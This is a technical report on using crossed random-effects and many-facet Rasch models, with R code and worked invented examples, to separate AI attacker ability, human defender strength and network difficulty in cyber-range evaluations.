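# Crossed random-effects and Rasch-type models for separating AI attacker, human defender and network effects

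## Why can a win rate not show how strong an AI attacker is?

Crossed random-effects models and Rasch models are statistical methods for results that depend on several things at once. In the classic case, an exam, whether a pupil answers a question correctly depends on both the pupil and the question. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised his model around 1960 to give each pupil and each question its own number. Similarly, when an AI system attacks a computer network defended by a team of people, the outcome depends on the attacker, the defenders and the network.

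Ordinary security tests have the same problem. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses red teams, testers who attack an organisation's systems with its consent. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test in which the red team took over the Windows domain of a critical infrastructure organisation. Staff had found early traces of the intrusion but did not act on them promptly, and the organisation lacked the technical controls to detect and respond to it. The attack might have failed if the staff had been quicker, the network better equipped or the red team less skilled, but a single breach can't show how much each factor contributed.

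### A live match

In this report, a match is one live run in which one AI attacker tries to reach a set goal in one network while one human team defends it. Matches take place on a cyber range, which is a simulated network. "Attacker" means an AI model together with the software, tools and budget it runs with. We treat these as one unit because rankings of complete systems are far more reliable than rankings of the underlying models, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found by analysing public leaderboards of AI agents. Changing the surrounding software can change which model comes out ahead. The simulated network, its weaknesses and the attacker's goal likewise form one unit of difficulty, called the network scenario, or "network" for short.

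The attacker starts with some form of access. It scans for machines, looks for weak services and stolen or guessable passwords, and moves from one machine to the next until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. On Zero Energy, a range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the goal was the stored password hash of one administrator account in the research part of a fictional company. The models started with a network connection but no login, and received only the objective, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

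*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes human defenders protecting a network of 37 machines. An automated attack tool worked on the network for two hours, roughly the time it needed to reach its goals when nobody interfered. The defenders saw a dashboard of alerts, some of them false because simulated employees were sending mail and opening files throughout. They could respond by powering a machine off or by cutting its traffic to the other parts of the network. Either move disrupts the organisation, because a machine that is off does no work.

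A win rate depends on what researchers count as success. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, counted captured flags (planted pieces of data) on some ranges and fully compromised machines on others. Nyberg and colleagues added up the cost of intrusion and the cost of lost service. One of their automated defenders had the lowest intrusion cost of all but the highest cost of lost service. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of AI agents that attack and defend at the same time, concluded that the effectiveness of defence depends critically on the success criterion. The simplest criterion is enough for now. A match scores 1 if the attacker reaches its goal in time and 0 if it does not.

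AI attackers now do very well against networks without human defenders. In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, an attack on a small undefended corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a hardened network with no planted way in. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

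Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but no security team watched it and nobody, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. An active defender can greatly reduce an attacker's success. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same AI attacker on the same ranges with and without an AI defender. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the share of flags captured fell from 100% to zero under the most effective defensive set-up. Zero Energy also shows that difficulty has to be estimated from results, because builders cannot judge a network's difficulty from its design alone. Zorz noted that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

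Runs without people are easy to repeat. AISI's *Incident Report* mentions one exercise with 122 runs of seven models on two ranges, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. Exercises with human teams are harder to repeat. The sixteenth Locked Shields, a large NATO live-fire exercise, had 16 defending teams, according to Computer Weekly. Cyber Fortress 2025, a two-week exercise led by the Virginia Army National Guard, drew 528 participants from 47 organisations, according to Amazon Web Services. Nyberg and colleagues collected about thirty episodes for each of their automated defenders but recruited five people.

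Money is one obstacle to playing every possible match, and the defenders' memory is another. Nyberg and colleagues restored the network from a snapshot before each episode so that every defender started from the same state, but a team can't be made to forget where the attacker came in. With four attackers, four teams and four networks, there are 64 possible matches. Playing them all would make every team defend each network four times, knowing it better each time. In practice, most attackers will face a given team only once or twice, and many combinations of attacker, team and network will never be played.

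### The same record, two opposite rankings

Suppose attacker A has played only against novices and won 73% of its matches, while attacker B has played only against experts and won 50%. A's higher win rate doesn't show that it is stronger, because it faced weaker opponents.

Suppose attackers and defenders are on one scale, where attacker A has ability 0, attacker B has ability 1, novice defenders have strength −1 and expert defenders have strength +1. All the networks are of average difficulty. An attacker's chance of success then depends only on its ability minus the defenders' strength. This difference is the logit of the probability of success, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1−p). A probability of 50% therefore means odds of 1 and a logit of 0, while 73% means odds of about 2.7 (2.7 successes for every failure) and a logit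 of about 1. Probabilities below 50% have negative logits. A logit x converts back to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−x)).

The logit of the attacker's chance of winning is the attacker's number minus the defender's. The full model also adds a baseline and subtracts a term for the network. A against novices has a logit of 0 − (−1) = 1, which is a 73% chance. B against experts has a logit of 1 − 1 = 0, which is a 50% chance. Swapping the opponents gives the other two cells.

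| | Novices (strength −1) | Experts (strength +1) |
|---|---|---|
| A (ability 0) | 73% | 27% |
| B (ability 1) | 88% | 50% |

B does better than A against either kind of team, but A has the higher overall win rate because it faced easier opponents. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two causes vary together, so the data cannot separate their effects.

The table also shows why the models add effects on the logit scale rather than in percentage points. B's extra unit of ability raises its win rate by 15 points against novices and 23 against experts, because the same change in logits changes a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100.

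More matches of the same kind would not help. After ten thousand of them, A's win rate would still be near 73% and B's near 50%, though we would know them more precisely. The same win rates would also arise if A had ability 1, B had ability 0, and every defender had strength 0. In that case, A really would be the stronger attacker. The two win rates alone cannot distinguish this case from the earlier one. A few matches with the opponents exchanged would show which is true.

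The network confounds the win rate in the same way. Novices defending a network two logits harder to attack than average hold A to a 27% win rate, the same rate as experts defending an average network.

Real contests have this flaw too, and sometimes the organisers can hardly avoid it. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes a US college competition in which Claude was a defender and the organisers attacked the competing teams live. Claude placed 10th of 28 in a qualifier, but the attackers had gone after it less aggressively than they went after the human teams. It placed 6th of 9 in the regional final, where only the human teams had to protect physical devices such as security cameras. Anthropic disclosed both differences, but the ranks alone are not enough to correct for them.

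### Crossed and nested, fixed and random

In the example, each group of defenders played against only one attacker. This design is nested, meaning that each unit of one kind belongs to just one unit of another kind. If the attackers exchanged opponents, so that units of one kind met several units of the other, the design would be crossed. Large evaluations often contain both patterns. In the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues studied, tasks are nested in benchmarks because every task belongs to one benchmark. Models and software set-ups are crossed because many models ran in more than one set-up and many set-ups hosted more than one model, although many combinations have no data.

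An effect is the amount that a particular unit adds to or subtracts from the logit, such as an attacker's ability, a team's strength or a network's difficulty. A fixed effect is an unknown number that the analyst estimates for one named unit without assuming that the units resemble each other. A random effect is an unknown number that the analyst treats as a draw from a population. The analyst also uses the data to estimate the spread of that population, which is the standard deviation of the effects. If the strengths of defending teams follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 logit, about two teams in three lie within one logit of the average. An attacker that wins half its matches against an average team would then win between 27% and 73% of its matches against any of those teams.

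The choice between fixed and random effects depends mostly on the question. Fixed effects are enough if only the four teams in the exercise matter. If the four stand in for teams that nobody has tested, the analyst needs random effects, which describe the population the teams come from. With random effects, the estimate for a unit with few results can also draw on the results of the others. A regression that contains both kinds of effect and models outcomes such as win or loss is called a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

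All this assumes that the effects add up, and an interaction is a departure from that. If B had won 80% of its matches against experts, with the other three cells of the table unchanged, its logit there would be 1.4. The general levels of B and of the experts predict 0, so B would have a particular advantage over experts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found something like this between defenders and networks. A small model, alias2-mini, defended a military intelligence scenario as well as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did. On an enterprise network it let the attacker take 11 of 13 machines, as many as fell with no defender, so a single number for its strength would be wrong on both networks. According to the paper, hardening already in place sustained the defence on the intelligence scenario, whereas on the enterprise network alias2-mini failed to change compromised credentials and locked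 itself out.

### Sixteen invented matches

This example uses an invented data set small enough to work through by hand. Each attacker, A1 to A4, meets each defending team, D1 to D4, once, on one of four networks, N1 to N4. Attacker i meets defender j on network ((i + j − 2) mod 4) + 1, so the networks shift by one place from each row to the next. A 1 means the intrusion succeeded.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Attacker's successes |
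|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 (N1) | 1 (N2) | 1 (N3) | 1 (N4) | 4 |
| A2 | 1 (N2) | 1 (N3) | 1 (N4) | 0 (N1) | 3 |
| A3 | 1 (N3) | 0 (N4) | 1 (N1) | 0 (N2) | 2 |
| A4 | 0 (N4) | 1 (N1) | 0 (N2) | 0 (N3) | 1 |
| Conceded by defender | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

By network, the attackers succeeded 3 times on N1, 2 on N2, 3 on N3 and 2 on N4.

These 16 of the 64 possible combinations were chosen so that every attacker meets each team once and each network once, and every team defends each network once. No attacker gets a higher total by facing weaker teams or easier networks, so the order A1, A2, A3, A4 is a fair comparison, unlike the earlier comparison of 73% with 50%.

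A win rate is still a very uncertain measure of an attacker's strength. For example, A4, the weakest attacker by its total, beat D2, a team that A3 failed to beat. This may be because N1, where A4 won, is easier than N4, where A3 lost. A4 may instead have a method that happens to work on D2, which would be an interaction, or it may have been lucky. Because each pair met only once, we can't tell which explanation is right.

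Luck can explain much of the difference between win rates in a table this small. If all four attackers were equally able and won each match with probability one half, each would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four of its matches, and the chance that at least one did so would be about 23%. A1's perfect record also can't be placed on the logit scale, because its observed odds of 4 to 0 have no finite logit. An infinite logit would mean that A1 cannot lose, and four matches are too few to show that.

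## How does one equation give attacker, defender and network each a number?

The model adds four numbers to get the logit of the attacker's chance of success:

logit P(intrusion succeeds) = m + a_i − d_j − s_k

Here a_i is the ability of attacker i, d_j is the strength of defender j and s_k is the difficulty of network scenario k. The baseline m is the logit for an average attacker against an average defender on an average network. The equation subtracts d_j and s_k, so a higher d_j means a stronger defender and a higher s_k means a harder network.

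If m is 0, an attacker of ability 1 facing a team of strength 0.5 on a network of difficulty −0.5 (a little easier than average) has a logit of 0 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is a 73% chance of success. Against a team one logit stronger (d = 1.5), the logit drops to 0 and the chance to 50%. A network one logit harder or an attacker one logit weaker would have the same effect. Each logit multiplies or divides the odds of success by about 2.7. Because attackers, teams and networks share one scale, an organiser can compare how much a better team and a harder network would each do to stop an intrusion.

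The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every attacker's ability and to every defender's strength leaves every prediction unchanged. Analysts usually set the averages for attackers, defenders and networks to zero, so an ability of 1 means one logit above the average attacker.

De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011) break models of this kind into three steps in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*. For a match, the model adds up the terms, converts the sum into a probability, and draws a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. Only the draw is random, so an attacker with a 73% chance of winning still loses about one match in four.

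The equation depends on several assumptions. It leaves out interactions, so an attacker that is one logit better than another against novices must also be one logit better against experts. Abilities and strengths stay the same from match to match, which rules out learning. Match results are independent given the three numbers, so if someone knew those numbers exactly, the result of one match would not help them predict the next.

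### From exam questions to raters

In Rasch's 1960 model, the logit of a correct answer is the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that the formula was not new. Rasch's main contribution was a principle he called specific objectivity, under which a comparison between two people must not depend on the questions used to make it.

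The earlier example of attackers A and B has this property. Against novices, B's odds of success were 7.4 and A's were 2.7. Against experts, B's were 1 and A's were 0.37. B's odds are 2.7 times A's in both cases, because dividing one attacker's odds by the other's cancels the defenders' strength.

Rasch's model also has an unusual property called sufficiency, which means that a person's total score holds all the information in the answers about that person's ability. In a passage quoted in *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?*, Rasch wrote that the best estimate of ability can come from the "raw score only". Truong and Koyejo prove this by showing that the ability parameter enters the probability of a whole set of answers only through the total.

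Suppose an attacker plays two matches and wins exactly one. The opposition, meaning the team's strength plus the network's difficulty, is one logit harder in the second match. The odds that the win came in the easier match are e to the power of 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. The attacker's ability cancels out of these odds, so a strong attacker and a weak one that each win once are equally likely to have won the easier match. Knowing which match the attacker won therefore adds no information about its ability beyond the number of wins.

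Beating a strong team counts for no more than beating a weak one, because an attacker that won only the harder match also lost the easier one, and the unexpected win and the unexpected loss offset each other exactly.

The same number of wins still indicates higher ability against harder opposition. If we know how hard the opposition was, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of wins equals the actual number. Suppose an attacker wins three of four matches against opposition of −1, 0, 0 and 1 logits. Its estimated ability is about 1.2, whichever match it lost. If all four opponents had been one logit harder, the same three wins would give an ability of about 2.2, although the raw win rate would still be 75%.

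The third term came from exams that people mark by judgement. Whether an essay passes depends on the writer, the question and how strict the rater is. In 1989, John Linacre modelled the logit of a pass as the writer's ability minus the question's difficulty minus the rater's severity. This is the many-facet Rasch model, in which each kind of unit is a facet. *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Eckes, 2009) introduces these models in a Council of Europe supplement on language examinations. The equation for a match replaces the writer with an attacker, the question with a network and the rater with a defending team.

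The analogy with raters carries over two assumptions. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that in the three-facet model every rater, severe or lenient, is more likely to pass better students. For matches, this means that the attackers would finish in the same order against every defending team, apart from luck. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* adds that the student, the question and the rater operate independently. Independence is more plausible for raters than for defenders, because a rater judges a finished essay, whereas a defending team changes the attack while it is happening. Cutting off one machine may stop an intrusion on one network but achieve nothing on another that has a second route to the goal.

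### From people and words to attackers and defenders

Experimental psychologists arrived at the same structure while working on a different problem. In a typical language experiment, many people respond to the same words. Researchers had long treated the people as a sample from a wider population. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, argued that the words are a sample too, since no experiment can include every possible word or sentence. Their model has crossed random effects for people and words.

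A constructed data set of three people and three words illustrates this. One person responded to one word in 466 milliseconds, compared with an average of 522.2 for that condition. The person was a fast responder, which took off 26.2 milliseconds, and people responded quickly to that word, which took off another 28.3. The remaining −2.0 was noise.

A match has the same structure, but with a logit instead of a response time and three crossed kinds of unit (attacker, defender and network) instead of two. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) extended the approach to two-valued outcomes such as win or loss. That version needs no separate noise term, because the outcome is already random given its probability.

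In this tradition, the software calculates the number for an individual unit, such as the adjustment for a person or word, after it estimates the model's parameters. Baayen and colleagues explain that these parameters are the average effects, the spreads of the random effects and any correlations between them.

### Where the traditions agree and where they part

The Rasch model is a mixed model. De Boeck and colleagues write it as a GLMM with a random effect for each person and a fixed effect for each question. Persons and questions can each be fixed or random, which gives four versions, and De Boeck described all four in 2008. Models with random questions were less familiar in testing, but they are the natural choice when the questions represent a larger pool.

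By then, the overlap had become a research programme. In 2004, De Boeck and Mark Wilson edited *Explanatory Item Response Models*, a book that treats item response models as generalized linear and nonlinear mixed models. It was a core text for De Boeck and Cho's training course, *IRT models and mixed models* (2011). *Estimating the Multilevel Rasch Model* (Doran, Bates and colleagues, 2007) used the general mixed-model package lme4 for people in groups, such as pupils in schools. Traditional Rasch methods treat these people as unrelated. Several defending teams from one company would raise the same problem.

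Researchers who study AI systems now use both names. Hardy and colleagues describe the logistic mixed models they fitted to leaderboards of AI agents as "random-item, many-facet Rasch models". *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Rasch model and splits an agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the surrounding software, or scaffold. Its equation, model ability plus scaffold ability minus task difficulty, differs from the match equation mainly in the sign of one term.

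Rasch modellers and mixed modellers disagree mainly about what to do when the data do not fit the model. As Truong and Koyejo describe it, the Rasch school treats the model as a requirement that the data must meet. On this view, questions that do not fit are not measuring the same thing as the others, and the tester should remove them. Wright, in *The origin of the Rasch model*, credits Rasch with turning psychometrics from a purely descriptive field into a science of objective measurement. Mixed modellers treat the equation as a description of the data and change it when it describes them badly. Baayen and colleagues call it an empirical question whether a model needs a random effect for people or for words.

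The small AI defender alias2-mini did well on one network and very badly on another. A strict follower of Rasch would respond by asking whether the two networks test the same skill, and might drop one of them. A mixed modeller would keep both and add a term for each combination of defender and network.

For live matches, describing the data is usually the better policy. An exam board can drop ten of its hundreds of questions with little loss, but an exercise with four networks can't easily drop one. The organisers presumably chose those networks because they wanted to know what happens on each. Removing the one that fits badly would improve the model's fit, but the results would leave out part of what they wanted to know. The Rasch school has a stronger case when the aim is a lasting scale for comparing attackers over several years. A network that an attacker can beat with little skill, through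 a configuration mistake, would be a poor item on that scale.

### Writing the model in software

The standard programs need one row per match. Here are four of the sixteen invented matches in that form:

| attacker | defender | network | success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | D1 | N1 | 1 |
| A2 | D4 | N1 | 0 |
| A3 | D2 | N4 | 0 |
| A4 | D2 | N1 | 1 |

The 48 combinations that nobody played have no row. The software treats these absent results as missing at random, which is harmless here because the organisers chose the matches by a fixed rotation. The results could have been misleading if the organisers had cancelled matches they expected the attacker to win easily.

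In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model with all three effects random is:

```
glmer(success ~ 1 + (1 | attacker) + (1 | defender) + (1 | network),
      family = binomial, data = matches)
```

Baayen and colleagues read the tilde as "depends on" and (1 | Item) as an adjustment to the baseline for each item. The formula therefore means that success depends on a baseline plus one adjustment for the attacker, one for the defender and one for the network. The word "binomial" specifies that each result is a win or a loss, and the program uses the logit scale by default.

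The formula has no minus signs because lme4 adds every effect. De Boeck and colleagues warn that their item effects therefore measure easiness, not difficulty. Similarly, an adjustment of −0.8 for D4 means that attackers do worse against that team, so its strength d is +0.8. Forgetting to flip the sign would reverse the team ranking.

*Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (Bürkner, 2019) shows how to fit such models with brms, another R package. The formula is the same, but the command is `brm` and the family is `bernoulli`. The method is Bayesian, so the analyst begins with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and brms returns a range of plausible values for every unknown.

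### Which effects should be random?

Baayen and colleagues argued for treating words as random effects, and the same argument applies to defenders and networks. Most people who run a live exercise want to know how an attacker would do against other teams, on networks that nobody has built yet. The teams should therefore be a reasonable sample of the population of defenders being studied. Volunteers for a NATO exercise, for example, are not typical of company security staff.

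Treating defenders as fixed effects suits a company that only wants to compare its own four teams. The analyst then does not have to assume that team strengths follow a bell curve or estimate their spread from only four teams.

The choice between fixed and random effects is harder for attackers. Fixed effects suit a reader who wants to know whether one named AI model is a stronger attacker than another. Random effects treat the models as a sample from a population, and it is unclear what that population would be. Hardy and colleagues treated their models as draws from the population of frontier models represented in their data. Truong and Koyejo object that the population of AI models is arbitrary, since it depends on which ones researchers choose to test. The draws also may not be independent, because models from the same developer are often alike. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues,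 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, lists model families among the sources of variation that an analyst may want to separate.

Rasch raised an older objection in *An Individual-Centered Approach to Item Analysis with Two Categories of Answers*. He argued that when testers judge a person by comparison with a population, the result isn't specific to that person. The objection applies to modelling attackers as random effects, because each attacker's estimate then depends partly on which other attackers took part.

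Even so, small data sets often force the choice. A1 has a perfect record, so lme4 cannot give it a finite estimate as a fixed effect. As a random effect, A1 gets a finite number because the program combines A1's record with the spread among attackers. In brms, an analyst can also keep A1 as a fixed effect and supply a prior that makes enormous abilities implausible. The default prior for fixed effects would not help because it is flat.

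The versions also differ in how much they try to learn from 16 matches:

| Attackers | Defenders and networks | Quantities to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | 10: a baseline and three differences for each kind of unit |
| fixed | random | 6: four attacker levels and two spreads |
| random | random | 4: a baseline and three spreads |

Making everything fixed can also make the estimates inconsistent, as De Boeck and colleagues note for the Rasch model with fixed persons and fixed questions. This means that adding more people does not remove the error, because each new person brings a few more answers but also one more unknown. The same would happen in an exercise that kept adding attackers while each of them played only four matches.

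For a large exercise with a few named AI models, a sensible default is to treat attackers as fixed effects and defenders and networks as random effects. The formula becomes `success ~ 0 + attacker + (1 | defender) + (1 | network)`. The 0 removes the common baseline, so each attacker's number is m + a_i, the logit of its chance of success against an average team on an average network. For the 16 invented matches, it is safer to treat attackers as random, or as fixed with a sensible prior.

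### Explaining the numbers with predictors

Predictors, which are measured facts about the units or the match, can partly explain why a good team has a strength of 0.8. Suppose that each year of a team's average experience adds 0.1 logits to its strength. A team averaging ten years would then be 0.8 logits stronger than a team averaging two. An attacker with an even chance against the less experienced team would succeed 31% of the time against the more experienced one.

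In the software, predictors are extra terms:

```
success ~ 1 + experience + log2(tokens) + generation +
          (1 | attacker) + (1 | defender) + (1 | network)
```

Here "tokens" is the budget, the amount of text the AI model may process during a match. Because the equation uses the base-2 logarithm of tokens, the coefficient is the gain in logits from doubling the budget. "Generation" could be 1 for an older model and 2 for its successor. The same model with two different budgets would count as two attackers, since the budget is part of what defines an attacker.

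The formula keeps the random effect for defenders after experience is added, because without it the model would give two teams with equal experience equal strength. De Boeck and colleagues describe the same mistake in an older test model that explained a question's difficulty entirely by the question's properties. Statistical tests almost always reject that model, and adding an error term for each question fixes it.

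Their example comes from a questionnaire about verbal aggression, in which 316 respondents said whether they would curse, scold or shout in frustrating situations. For an average person, the logit of wanting to curse when someone else was to blame was 1.72, a probability of 85%. When the respondents themselves were to blame, the logit was 1.06 lower and the probability was 66%. After allowing for the properties of the questions, the remaining spread was 0.21 logits among questions about what people would want to do and 0.46 among questions about what they would do, much smaller than the spread of 1.37 among people. A similar analysis of networks might use properties such as the number of machines or the presence of automated protection.

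Ge and colleagues took this further with coding tasks. They estimated the difficulty of tasks that AI agents had already tried, then trained a regression to predict difficulty from features such as the problem statement and test cases. On all four benchmarks, this method predicted success on new tasks better than each agent's average success rate did. An equivalent for cyber ranges would let organisers estimate how hard a network is before any team has defended it, though it would need data from many more than four networks.

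Predictors can also make the bell-curve assumption more believable. If half the teams are novices and half are experts, their strengths may form two humps instead of one. If the model includes a term for expertise, the random effects only have to describe how teams differ within each group.

However, the sixteen matches involve only four teams, so the slope for experience rests on four points. Anything else that sets the experienced teams apart, such as better tools, will look like an effect of experience. A predictor that describes attackers, such as model generation, also can't be combined with fixed effects for every attacker, because those effects already absorb every difference between attackers. An analyst who wants to study generations therefore has a reason to treat attackers as random effects.

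### A separate slope for each network

In the equation, one logit of attacker ability has the same effect on the log-odds of success on every network. That may be wrong, because success on some networks may depend mainly on skill, and on others mainly on whether the attacker happens to try the right machine early. The two-parameter model allows for this by multiplying the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope, called discrimination, that varies by network. An attacker one logit above a network's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if the slope is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2.

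This model is no longer a GLMM, because it multiplies unknowns instead of only adding them. De Boeck and colleagues explain that lme4 therefore cannot fit it, but Bürkner shows that brms can. The attacker's total is also no longer a sufficient statistic, since a win on a network with a steep slope counts for more than a win on one with a shallow slope.

Proponents of the Rasch model distrust the extra parameter on principle. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* asks why people shouldn't have a "sensitivity" if questions need a discrimination. The general reply, according to Truong and Koyejo, is that most real tests contain questions with different slopes and a model should reflect this. That reply is convincing when there are thousands of answers.

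Sixteen matches are too few to give every network and every team its own slope. Doing so would raise the number of unknowns in the all-fixed model from 10 to 16, one for each match. In the invented data, the attackers with the higher totals won on N2, N3 and N4, and those with the lower totals lost. If we ignore the defenders, the best-fitting slope on each of these networks is therefore infinite, which would mean that skill alone decides the result. On N1, A2 lost while the weaker A3 and A4 won, so the best-fitting slope would be negative, which would mean that more skill makes an attacker less likely to win. The simpler equation explains A2's loss more plausibly, because A2's opponent on N1 was D4, which conceded only one match in four.

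## Which match schedules allow the three effects to be told apart?

Software will fit the equation to any list of matches, but on some schedules a strong attacker can't be told apart from weak opposition, however many results are collected. Whether a schedule has this problem depends only on who meets whom and on which network, so organisers can check it before the first match. Raw win rates hide the problem, and *Judging Plans and Facets*, a guide to the Rasch program Facets, notes that raw scores avoid it only by treating all judges as equally severe.

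### Attackers and defenders alone

Leave the networks aside for a moment. Draw a dot for each attacker and each team, and a line for each match between them. This drawing is a graph, and it is connected if the lines lead from any dot to any other. Hardy and colleagues prove that a connected graph is enough to determine every difference between two attackers and every difference between two teams. The proof has four steps:

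1. Suppose two sets of numbers predict the same logit, m + a_i − d_j, for every match on the schedule.
2. Let x be the amount by which A1's level, m + a_1, differs between the two sets. If A1 met D1, then D1's strength must also differ by x, or the prediction for that match would change.
3. Every other attacker that met D1 must then differ by x too, and so must every team that those attackers met.
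4. In a connected graph this chain reaches everyone. All the levels differ by the same x, so the differences between attackers and between teams are the same in both sets.

If the match graph is connected, only the zero point of the scale remains undetermined. If the graph splits into two separate parts, each part can be shifted by its own constant x, so estimates can't be compared between them. This is why attacker A, which met only novices, couldn't be compared with attacker B, which met only experts.

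Labour economists use the same graph to separate workers' effects on pay from firms' effects. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that workers who change jobs supply the lines. If nobody moved between firms 1 and 2, economists can still compare them through people who moved between firms 1 and 3 and people who moved between firms 2 and 3.

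### Two blocks that share every network

With three kinds of unit, a connected graph is no longer enough. Here is another way to schedule 16 matches, with each pair meeting on two networks:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | N1, N2 | N3, N4 | – | – |
| A2 | N3, N4 | N1, N2 | – | – |
| A3 | – | – | N1, N2 | N3, N4 |
| A4 | – | – | N3, N4 | N1, N2 |

The schedule looks fair because every attacker and every defending team plays each network once. The two blocks share all four networks, so a graph of all twelve units would be connected.

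If we add 2 logits to the abilities of A3 and A4 and to the strengths of D3 and D4, the two changes cancel in every match of the second block, and the first block is unaffected. The old and new numbers therefore fit the results equally well, but they give different predictions for matches that nobody played. If every effect was 0 before the change, A1's chance of beating D3 falls from 50% to 12%, and A3's chance of beating D1 rises from 50% to 88%.

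The shared networks don't help because they only show how much harder one network is than another. If A3 and A4 win often on all four, they may be strong or their opponents may be weak. A good fit doesn't rule out this ambiguity. Gaure (2013), in *Multicollinearity, identification, and estimable functions*, points out that this kind of ambiguity affects only predictions outside the observed data.

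The same thing happens by accident in exam marking. According to *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, raters who are supposed to change partners may not do so unless supervised. All the examinees then answer the same questions, but the raters and examinees split into groups that don't overlap.

One bridging match, such as A1 against D3 on any network, fixes the design because the added 2 logits no longer cancel in that match. However, that single win or loss is the only result that depends on the gap between the blocks. If A1 wins, the best-fitting gap is infinite. A usable estimate requires several bridging matches with mixed results, or some help from partial pooling. The schedule can include bridges without adding matches. For example, if A1 and A3 swap opponents on N1, the schedule gains two bridges, and every attacker and team still plays each network once.

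### The rank check

The general test uses the design matrix, a table with one row per match and one column per unknown. Its rank is the number of independent quantities that the matches can determine. With I attackers, J teams and K networks, the rank should be

1 + (I − 1) + (J − 1) + (K − 1),

which counts one baseline and the differences within each kind of unit. For four of each, that is 10. The rotation in the invented data set reaches 10, the two unlinked blocks reach only 9, and a bridging match brings them up to 10. In R, the check takes two lines:

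```
X <- model.matrix(~ attacker + defender + network, data = matches)
qr(X)$rank
```

The calculation needs no results, so organisers can run it on a draft schedule. According to *Connectedness and optimality in multidimensional designs* (1975), the shortfall is also the number of matches to add, provided organisers choose the right ones. Three unlinked blocks would need two linking matches. The smallest schedule that works for four attackers, four teams and four networks has 10 matches, but it leaves none spare for checking the model.

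Inspecting the graphs by eye can miss a schedule that fails to separate the three effects. Suppose an organiser has seven networks, roughly in order of difficulty, and moves each attacker up one network with each new team. A1 meets D1 to D4 on N1 to N4, A2 meets them on N2 to N5, and so on up to A4, who meets them on N4 to N7. All 16 pairs meet, and the graphs of attackers and teams, attackers and networks, and teams and networks are all connected. Yet every prediction stays the same if we raise the strengths of A1 to A4 by 0, 1, 2 and 3 logits, lower those of D1 to D4 by the same amounts, and raise the difficulties of N1 to N7 by 0 to 6 logits in steps of one. The rank of the design matrix is 12 when it should be 13. Demographers have the same problem with age, calendar year and year of birth, where any two fix the third. The rotation in the invented data avoids it by returning to N1 after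 N4, so no steady trend can run through the networks.

Gaure (2013), in *lfe*, wrote that he knew of no general solution to the identification problem for more than two factors. One simple rule is sufficient but stricter than necessary. It links two matches if they differ in only one unit, for example if they have the same attacker and network but different teams. The matches within a linked group determine all differences. The invented rotation fails this rule because changing an attacker's opponent always changes the network too. The rule puts each of the 16 matches in its own group, although the schedule has the full rank of 10. In one of Gaure's examples, with 1,000 random observations and three factors of 50 levels, the largest linked group had 29 observations, while the rank showed that the data determined all the differences. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* describes a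 related rule for three-facet ratings, which merges groups only if they share elements of two facets. A program that relies on such a rule may warn about a sound schedule, and checking the rank can show whether the warning is correct.

### Comparisons that random effects supply anyway

If the analyst makes attackers and defenders random effects, the software returns an estimate for everyone in the two unlinked blocks, and nothing in the output looks wrong. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (Abowd and McKinney, 2023) presents this as an advantage for wage data, since the method gives an estimate for every worker and firm, however they are connected. But comparing estimates between blocks requires assuming that all the defenders come from one population and all the attackers from another.

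Suppose the average logit is 1 in the first block and 0 in the second. The difference could mean that A3 and A4 are weaker attackers, that D3 and D4 are stronger teams, or both. The model splits the difference between attackers and teams in proportion to their variances. If attackers and teams have equal spreads, it puts A3 and A4 half a logit below A1 and A2, and D3 and D4 half a logit above D1 and D2. If the spread among teams is twice as large, it attributes 0.2 logits to the attackers and 0.8 to the teams. The data can't show which split is right because there are no matches between the blocks. With both spreads at 1 logit, the standard deviation of the estimated gap between the two pairs of attackers stays at about 0.7 logits, however many more matches are played within the blocks.

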